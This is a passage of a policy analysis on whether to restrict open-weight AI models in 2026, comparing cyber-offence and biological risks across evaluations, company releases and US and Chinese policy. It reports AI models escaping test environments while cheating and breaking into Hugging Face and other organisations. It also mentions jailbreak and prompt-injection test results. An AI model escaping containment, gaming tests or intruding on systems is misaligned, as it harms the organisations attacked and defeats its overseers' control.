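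Governments reacted quickly. In June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, a reportedly safer version that Anthropic had released to the public. It lifted the controls after about three weeks, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The same month, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber offence and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

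In July an AI system broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker. It got in through a malicious dataset, collected login credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI then disclosed that its models had done it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails for a cyber test, and the models escaped the test environment while trying to cheat. Anthropic then checked its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, starting in April.

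All of these models were closed, so the incidents are not evidence that open weights cause cyberattacks. Like the state-linked groups that NTIA discussed in 2024, the group in the espionage case chose a closed model even though open ones were available. The Hugging Face attack is more relevant to open weights because OpenAI had to switch off its models' guardrails, and anyone who downloads an open model can do the same. But no person chose Hugging Face as a target, so the attack is also evidence about loss of control.

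### How far behind are open models?

The argument from closed models against releasing open weights makes three claims. A closed model can carry out serious attacks, an open model will match it within months, and attackers will use the open model before defenders are ready. Researchers have measured how long open models take to match closed ones.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open models with earlier closed ones on two tests. The first was 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does, with five attempts at each. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

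| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarised this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On the network attack, only GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models, fits the 4 to 7 month range. The open models were also cheaper. A full run of the attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

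Results from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, support the estimate for short tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. For this model, at least, the lag was shorter in hacking than in general ability.

AISI's estimate has several limits. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, so the comparison has the least data on the most dangerous capabilities. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had few such simulations. It didn't try to optimise the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested only cyber ability and warned against drawing conclusions about anything else. Semafor's *Open-weight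 AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) nevertheless mentioned biological capabilities when it reported the estimate.

AISI's results don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps, so it cautioned against adding 4 to 7 months to April 2026 and expecting an open model as capable as Mythos Preview between August and November. The first results after Mythos suggest that a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what an attacker could do. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running any code the attacker chooses. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

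### GLM-5.2 on cyber offence and biology

The non-profit SaferAI and CAISI both tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology. SaferAI put it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given by SaferAI. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models it was compared with.

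These refusal results matter less than what the model can do because, as CAISI noted, users can get around an open model's safeguards. SaferAI found a short lag in capabilities for both harms, so the lag alone is no reason to rank one above the other.

Cyber tests are closer to real misuse than most biology tests are, though, so the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable. In a cyber test, the model breaks into a computer. In most biology tests, it answers questions or writes a plan, and a person would still have to do the laboratory work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that models matched its biology and chemistry experts on open-ended questions in 2024, a year before any model completed an expert-level cyber task. If high scores led to harm equally quickly in both fields, biological misuse should have come first. It may also have lagged because far more people want to steal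 data than start an epidemic.

Even in cyber offence, short tests can overstate a model's ability. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and found that it did better on self-contained technical tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended research on real targets (*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

### Misuse so far and the worst case

Criminals are already using AI in cyberattacks. In its September 2026 commentary, RUSI cites a Google report from May about criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale. Google was highly confident that AI had helped develop the exploit. In June, Anthropic documented growing use of models to write malware, steal login details and extract data.

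Most documented cases still involve closed models, and RUSI recommends preparing the police by clarifying how British investigatory powers apply to open models before criminals routinely use such models. Its argument does not depend on withholding weights.

There is less direct evidence on open models. The security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The attackers may not have used an open-weight model, because an open-source agent program can send its requests to a closed one.

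Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes an attacker who gave Claude vague prompts that showed little skill. Claude looked for weak points, wrote code to exploit them and collected the data. People feared AI would give amateurs this kind of help in biology, and here it gave that help in a real cyberattack. The attacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the newsletter argues that Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally, would now do just as well. If so, withholding the next open model would not stop ordinary hacking, because Qwen 3.6 is already available.

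Biology has no equivalent record. The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September involved working scientists whose intentions the company could not establish. SecureBio, the non-profit that helped test gpt-oss, assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would substantially enable a catastrophe with chemical or biological weapons. According to the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio called the risk "very low but not negligible" for known kinds of weapon, and low but substantially uncertain for new kinds. An open model with the same abilities might be riskier, because nobody could monitor its users.

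The argument for ranking biological risk first therefore rests on the worst case. A cyberattack on hospitals or a power grid could kill people and cost billions of dollars, but it would not spread from person to person. Mythos makes a severe cyberattack more likely and may increase the damage one could do, but it does not bring that damage close to the toll of a pandemic.

### An open model in the hands of defenders

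Hugging Face's response to the July attack is the best counter-example to the cyber argument against open-weight release. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attackers had done. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that no stolen credentials or data from the attack left its systems.

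Like Hugging Face, the security company Graphistry found GLM-5.2 useful for defence, rating it comparable to leading US models at investigating security incidents, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that closed models also regularly refuse people who have permission to test a client's systems. It argues that a provider's safeguards, which the attacker's operator had switched off in July, mainly restrict people who follow the rules.

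Hugging Face said the case was not an argument against safety measures on closed models, and recommended having a capable model ready to run on one's own hardware before an attack. Closed providers could solve part of the problem by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer refusals. GLM-5.2 was only about a month old, but nobody has shown that an older open model would have failed. The case therefore supports having good open models more than it supports releasing each new one immediately.

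Biologists also benefit from open models, but there is no comparable emergency in which an open language model did what closed ones refused to do. In a July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei disputed the claim in that month's industry letter that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and gave biology as his example.

### What a delay can buy

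AISI sees the lag between closed and open models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get an open model that finds the same ones. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, and some old equipment never gets them.

A few months would help much less against a new pathogen. Amodei argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, but defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. The Center for AI Safety makes a similar point about vaccines.

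The two harms therefore support different policies. Cyber offence is a good reason to delay releasing weights so that defenders can use the model first. If biological uplift is real, a six-month delay would leave people almost as exposed as before, so biology is a reason to withhold weights until defences exist. That might take many years, and such a large restriction needs stronger evidence than anyone has produced so far.

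Delaying attackers' access to advanced models is useful only if defenders use the time. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from attackers may draw money and attention away from repairing weak infrastructure. Mishcon de Reya expects capable attackers to get these tools eventually and wants engineers to build systems that stay secure when they do. These objections don't show that a delay is worthless, but they are good reasons to judge it by how many systems defenders repair.

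### Can developers filter out the danger?

Users can't unlock dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. By contrast, AISI reports that people need only minutes and dozens of training examples to undo current methods for making a model resist tampering.

Filtering training data suits biology better than cyber offence. The most dangerous virology is a small part of the scientific literature, and most users never need it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing material related to biological threats. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and they were far smaller than the leading open models. OpenAI's milder filter for gpt-oss had little effect, so it isn't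 clear how well the method works in models as large as the leading ones.

Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming, because a model that understands code well enough to repair a flaw can usually recognise one to exploit. Z.AI's experience with its next model, GLM-5.3, supports this. The company says in the model's description, *GLM-5.3*, that it kept GLM-5.2's base model and that every gain came from later training. Some of that training was practice at finding flaws, but Z.AI says cyber ability still grew "faster than we expected". The model's score for exploiting flaws more than doubled.

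Removing hacking manuals from the original training data would probably not have prevented this. Z.AI could have left out the practice on cyber tasks, which would have made the model less useful to defenders, but GLM-5.2's weights were already public and someone else with enough computing power could have attempted similar training. Filtering training data is a more promising fix for biology than any available for cyber offence. If it works on full-size models, a developer could publish a model's weights without the most dangerous biological knowledge, and biology would become a weaker reason to withhold them.

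### How advocates now order the two harms

In 2023 Amodei told senators that biology was the danger to prepare for over the next two or three years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he treated cyber risk as already present and wrote that biological risks "may soon follow", with serious risks from AI autonomy perhaps soon after. His main evidence was Mythos Preview.

Amodei also moved from asking for transparency to asking for binding rules. Under his proposal, outside testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyber offence, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only over one or more of these risks. The rule would treat biological weapons and cyber offence equally, even though he thinks only the cyber risk has arrived.

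In his July post, Amodei ranked both harms below the danger that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He thought this danger did not depend on whether the models were open. He also denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open weights, and said testing should determine whether a particular open model was too risky.

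Anthropic sells closed models, so compulsory tests could burden its open-weight competitors more than they burden Anthropic. Mishcon de Reya calls the proposed exemption for less capable models a genuine attempt to address this objection, but does not want AI companies to set the threshold alone.

### Z.AI's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios, the company would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls. Tse and colleagues had described the staged release only in terms of dual-use risks, but Z.AI's stated concern was cyber offence.

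Z.AI said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 critical or high-severity ones, and that some were in Linux and other widely used software. If that count is right, even two weeks could have given some maintainers a useful start on fixes.

In the company's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, compared with 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse at building working attacks, completing 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 293. GLM-5.3 was worrying, but less dangerous than its flaw-finding score suggests, because finding flaws helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

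The delay may not have hurt Z.AI much. It was already selling access to the model, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before the larger model's were due. A two-week gap wasn't unusual either, since Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and planned to publish its weights at the end of the month. Z.AI has since released GLM-5.3's weights, and the model's Hugging Face page has shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

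Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch by warning that open models with near-frontier cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His warning could still be right even though he was criticising a competitor a few weeks after his own company's models had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI had also postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, but Altman mentioned only "high-risk areas", whereas Z.AI named the specific harm. As far as the public record shows, no developer of a leading language model has cited biological weapons as its reason for delaying open weights.

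### Possible limits in China

China's government may restrict open weights more than any company has. In June 2026 the Commerce Ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, three people told Reuters. Knobloch reports in *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models* that two of them said the discussions covered both open and closed models.

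Forkast describes a three-tier proposal. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the government could keep the most sensitive models inside the country. The scope and timing were still under discussion. Such a rule would matter a great deal because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were each among the most capable open models when they came out.

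The motive is less clear than the proposal. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls on chip sales to China, sees growing concern in Beijing about the hacking abilities of Chinese models. The reporting also points to a wish to protect advanced AI as a national asset and a fear that others will use American models to exploit flaws in Chinese software. That fear is a cyber concern, but keeping Chinese models at home would do little to address it. None of these accounts gives biological weapons as a reason.

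The government may also leave things as they are. Leaders of Chinese AI companies reported no official pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the July conference in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in his speech there, though The Wire China notes that he also warned about the pace of AI. Z.AI, one of the companies the ministry consulted, published GLM-5.3's weights a few weeks later.

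### Cyber offence and biology on the four-level scale

The table covers only biological risk and cyber offence. A dash means the harm was neither given as a reason nor tested for. The three entries on closed models score only 2 (assessed). They provide evidence about cyber offence, but the companies were restricting access to a service and had no plan to publish the weights. Amodei's proposal scores 3 (blocking) for both harms, although no government has adopted it. The 1 for China's possible limits is generous, because the reports leave the motive uncertain.

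| Decision or document | Models concerned | Cyber offence | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's espionage report (November 2025) | Closed | 2 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, restricted access (April 2026) | Closed | 2 | – |
| Amodei's testing proposal (June 2026) | Open and closed | 3 | 3 |
| China's possible limits (reported July 2026) | Open and closed | 1 | – |
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Open | 2 | 2 |
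| SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 (2026) | Open | 2 | 2 |
| AISI's estimate of the lag (July 2026) | Open | 2 | – |
| GLM-5.3, weights delayed two weeks (August 2026) | Open | 4 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, restricted cyber abilities (September 2026) | Closed | 2 | – |
| RUSI's commentary (September 2026) | Open | 1 | – |

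## What happened to the biological argument when US policy turned toward open weights?

Since January 2025 the US government has dropped biological weapons as a possible reason to limit open weights, but kept them as a reason for other measures, especially the screening of synthetic DNA orders. When it set up tests for new AI models in 2026, it reportedly chose hacking ability as the trigger and exempted open-weight models. Restrictions that officials have imposed or proposed since then target Chinese models, mainly because of concerns about data security, dependence on China and the copying of American technology.

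### What the revocation changed

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended a requirement that the largest developers tell the government who held their models' weights and what their safety tests had found. It lifted no restrictions on open-weight models, because the order had imposed none. The reporting requirement applied to most models starting at 10²⁶ operations of training computation. Biological risk was the only harm with its own lower threshold, which was 10²³ operations, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

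The order had also required institutions that received federal research money to buy DNA from suppliers that screened orders. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy the DNA, so a supplier can check both the sequence and the customer.

This measure soon came back. While the White House was preparing a new AI policy, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked it to preserve the screening framework, have government testers look for biosecurity vulnerabilities in AI models, and invest in data and computing for biosecurity. None of these requests was for a limit on publishing weights. In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which renewed the condition on federal funding, as the center's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains.

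### The AI Action Plan

The White House set out its new policy on open weights in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values," it wrote, in a passage FedScoop quoted. It expected open models to become global standards in some areas of business and research, which would give them "geostrategic" value. Developers would decide whether to release their models openly, and the government would create a supportive environment. NTIA, which had weighed the risks of open weights for President Biden a year earlier, would help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

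Biology has its own section in the plan, separate from the one on open models. The White House acknowledged that AI could give malicious people new ways to make dangerous pathogens, and proposed three responses:

- Institutions with federal research funding must use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with real enforcement instead of voluntary promises.
- The White House science office should bring government and industry together so that suppliers can share information about suspicious customers.
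- CAISI, the government's testing body for AI, should build and maintain tests of models for national security risks.

CAISI also received wider testing duties. It was to work with leading developers on risks such as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, examine Chinese models for security flaws and foreign influence, and study those models' spread abroad.

The plan therefore still described biological risk as a danger that AI makes worse, but it shifted the remedy from models to laboratory suppliers. By contrast, it directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk.

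### Screening as a substitute for restriction

There is a good case for reducing biological risk by screening orders at DNA suppliers. Screening works the same way whether a customer got help from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. It also covers people using models they have already downloaded, which limits on future releases cannot do. A government that wants open models to spread can consistently support screening, and so can someone who doubts that models provide any uplift.

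But screening is only a partial substitute. The plan's rule applies to institutions with federal grants, so it would affect an attacker working alone only indirectly, if suppliers that wanted grant-funded customers ended up screening everyone. Some DNA suppliers are abroad, and some laboratories can make their own DNA. A biological design tool might also propose a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble any on a screening list.

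The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a July 2026 essay on US policy options for open-weight biosecurity risk, starts from the unmonitored use and retraining of downloaded models, which screening does not address. The essay also points out that the best open-weight models are Chinese and that leading Western companies increasingly keep theirs closed. A US-only limit on publishing weights would therefore miss the most capable open models, which weakens the case for one.

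### What the government tested in DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models show which harms the government examined once it had the task.

The first was NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reported on performance, cost, security, political bias and popularity, and none of its key findings concerned biological weapons. When testers used a common trick to get past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading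 Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

CAISI compared models by country, and one of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the results don't measure the marginal risk of publishing weights. The best American model also solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, which, if anything, makes DeepSeek less worrying as a tool for attackers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead warned customers that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

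NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, covered hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge, mathematics, censorship and popularity. The science questions measured general knowledge, not whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss, an American company's open-weight model, on one of two cyber benchmarks (50.5% against 42.2%) and lost on the other (40.0% against 49.5%), so its release added little to the hacking ability already freely available.

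In July 2026, CAISI included biology when it compared GLM-5.2's refusals with those of American models. A week later, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 only for hacking, as reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

The near-absence of biology is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government might run biological tests and keep the results secret to avoid helping attackers. Even so, the public case against these models has rested on other grounds.

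### The testing framework of August 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invited AI companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order also warned against "overly burdensome regulation". CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* connects the order with concern about models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that find long-overlooked flaws in important software.

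On 4 August officials explained the details to leading AI companies in a closed meeting, as Ramkumar (2026) first reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. People familiar with the matter said the government would ask a company to submit a model only if it was American, closed and among the best at cybersecurity and hacking. That would probably mean models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Open-weight models from American companies such as Nvidia would be exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

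Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt from US testing, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Xinhua, China's state news agency, summarizes the American coverage in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) and adds that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities jumped.

If these accounts are right, biological risk does not affect which models get tested. A model that was outstanding at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be tested, whether open or closed. But the accounts come from unnamed sources, and the White House had not published the framework. UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that sharing the framework with only a few companies left outsiders unable to tell how the government judges safety.

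Exempting open models is hard to justify by risk alone. Testing before release is most valuable for open weights because, unlike closed models, they cannot be withdrawn afterwards. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, offered a different kind of reason, saying that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" to play and that formal regulation would strangle innovation and "be obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished.

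A better defence is that tests of closed models give early warning of what open models will soon be able to do, as NTIA planned in 2024. But NTIA also wanted the government to be able to restrict weights if the warning was serious enough, and the reported framework includes no such power.

The exemption also doesn't stop the government from testing open models. The British and American institutes had to limit which tests they ran on Kimi K3, but they published their results on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. They had no power to delay the release.

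The strongest federal action against any model that summer targeted closed ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that when the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic could not have cut off access this way if the weights had been published.

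### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 some officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and much of the industry objected. By early August, 235 companies had signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while The Indian Express attributes it to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

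The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because outsiders can break into them or misuse them, and the models can fail in ways nobody outside the company detects. They added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open models let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also defended distillation (training one model on another's answers) as a normal technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft.

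These arguments apply better to cybersecurity, where defenders can often patch a flaw, than to biology. Researchers examining an open model may find that it gives dangerous advice about viruses, but they can't fix the copies that other people have downloaded.

Dario Amodei used that difference in a reply that Anthropic published three days later. His second concern, after authoritarian power, included cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with "serious alignment problems". But his example of attackers outpacing defenders was purely biological, a pandemic weapon that can be made quickly while the defence against it takes years.

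The claim that defence is slow is well supported, but the claim that a weapon could be made quickly is a forecast. Amodei wrote only that models "may" be able to help in this way. He treated this as a question for testing to settle, which is fair, but it means that the biological argument in the 2026 debate, much like the one at the 2023 Senate hearing, was a warning about models that did not yet exist.

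Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He also thought that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted three things:

1. tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China;
2. action against distillation on an industrial scale;
3. compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

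Only the third deals directly with biological misuse, and Amodei conceded that it would have to apply worldwide, including in China. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-enabled biological weapons because it has as much to lose from them as anyone. He also allowed that open-weight models could become safer, citing research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on new ways of training them.

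Eight days later the White House told companies about its voluntary testing framework, which exempted open models and used hacking rather than biological risk as the trigger for tests. Bloomberg called this a setback for Amodei, and on biology those terms made the setback nearly complete.

Nvidia, like Anthropic, had money at stake in the dispute. It gains when many companies run their own models, because they all need chips.

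### The case against Chinese models

Congress had been building a separate case since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025. That April, the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a threat to national security. The committee accused it of sending Americans' data to China, slanting answers towards Communist Party propaganda, copying American models and using restricted Nvidia chips, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (March 2026) describes China's open models as a way for the country to strengthen its industrial dominance.

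In April 2026 the chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began investigating American companies that used Chinese models. In a letter to Airbnb, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the China committee cited Chinese laws that can compel companies to help the security services, and research by the security company CrowdStrike linking flaws in DeepSeek's code to political triggers. Moolenaar said the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*.

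One of the complaints does resemble the misuse argument. The committees worried that Chinese companies were copying American models and reselling their abilities without the original safety protections. A copy without those protections could help a bioterrorist or a fraudster, and the committees' announcement did not single out either. A bill introduced that month to punish distillation had a narrower justification. Its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, spoke of economic theft and of keeping American cyber capabilities from China, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports.

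In an order signed on 24 July 2026, the date on the industry letter, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) required civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems. It did not publish the order until October. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* quotes the department's claim that DeepSeek "presents multiple threat vectors". DHS cited the storage of user data in China, weaknesses in DeepSeek's security and the chance of inaccurate, biased or harmful answers. It also said the models themselves might contain malware, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*.

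Most of these reasons concern DeepSeek's app and online service. If an agency downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers, its prompts don't travel to China. But the order also covers products that other companies have built with DeepSeek's models, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) points out, and for those the main justification has to be the worry about hidden flaws. The choice of DeepSeek also suggests that dangerous abilities weren't the government's main concern. If they had been, it would have started with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which were more capable than anything CAISI had tested from DeepSeek in 2025. The order also restricts use by civil servants, who were never the people expected to build a biological weapon.

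Garbarino and Moolenaar published their House report on 20 November, with 12 recommendations. They wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contracts and remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Uren (2026), who reviewed the report for Lawfare, agreed with it overall but found its security case vague. The committees warned that ordinary security tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren replied that this is true of any AI system. He worried more about dependence on Chinese models, because they are good enough and far cheaper. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

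The committees' main remedy for dependence is more American open-weight models. They proposed a national programme that would give American open-weight developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. Cursor, whose programming tool is built partly on a Kimi model, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

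That month the Treasury and the White House science office were also discussing whether to require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Three people described the plan to Reuters, whose story appeared in the Hindustan Times. The aim was to discourage dependence on Chinese AI without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. Moolenaar welcomed the idea and said that risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own machines.

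On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support for" open-weight models. The same story, which HuffPost ran as *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*, describes Amodei's objections and gives biological weapons as its one example of the harm he fears. But the White House's August technology strategy lists 15 critical fields and never mentions open weights, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026), though the strategy's lists were not meant to be complete.

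### Four reasons with different remedies

Biology differs from the other reasons in whom it protects and in what would solve the problem.

| Reason | Who is at risk | Does it apply to weights run on a company's own computers? | Would a good American open model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security | People and organisations using the model | Only if the model has hidden flaws | Yes |
| Dependence | American industry | Yes | Yes |
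| Distillation | The American developers whose models others copy | Yes, since the copying came first | Partly, by taking customers from the copies |
| Biological weapons | Everyone | Yes | No; it would be one more model to misuse |

The last column shows why the biological argument has had limited success in Washington. The first three reasons support publishing better American weights, but the biological one applies equally to American and Chinese models. An official who accepted all four would have to decide whether competing with DeepSeek is worth giving attackers a stronger tool. Nobody in the administration has explained publicly how to make that choice. The House programme's shared testing facilities could run biological tests, which would be one way to compete while addressing the biological risk.

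### Last safety reason, or displaced by rivalry?

On one reading of these two years, biology is the only safety reason the government still accepts. The Action Plan kept a section on it, while disinformation disappeared from federal guidance. DNA screening continued under a new president, and even the disputes about China don't rule out concern about biological risk. Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist in Sydney, calls the biological risk from open models "largely neglected" amid the US-China rivalry, but he argues, and Amodei agrees, that both countries have an interest in managing it together.

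This reading overstates the role of biological risk. The government also treats cyber offence as a safety concern, since a model's hacking ability triggers government tests and led the government to block foreigners from using two Anthropic models. It treats abuse imagery as a concern too, because Trump signed the Take It Down Act. Biological risk still has a place in DNA policy and in the government's testing duties, but decisions about weights do not rest on it.

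The opposite reading is that rivalry with China has displaced every safety argument against open weights. The Action Plan described open models as valuable for their influence abroad, and the measures against Chinese models mostly concern dependence and data. Where writing on China mentions biological weapons, they can be one concern among many. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists them with military and cyber capabilities, then turns to censorship, espionage and economic dependence.

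This is nearly right for open weights but overstated for AI policy in general. An administration that cared only about beating China would hardly have forced its own leading company to switch off two models. Rivalry also doesn't fully explain the August exemption, which covers Chinese open models as well as American ones. Dislike of regulation, together with the difficulty of getting Chinese companies to volunteer for American testing, explains it better.

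A simpler possible explanation is that officials never had enough evidence of biological uplift to justify restricting weights. NTIA reached that conclusion under Biden, six months before the change of president, and recommended monitoring. The two administrations' positions on restrictions are therefore closer than their language suggests. The larger difference is that NTIA wanted thresholds at which the government would act, and the Trump administration has published none. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a middle course close to Amodei's, in which every highly capable model would face the same tests before and after release, wherever it comes from.

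### US policy on the four-level scale

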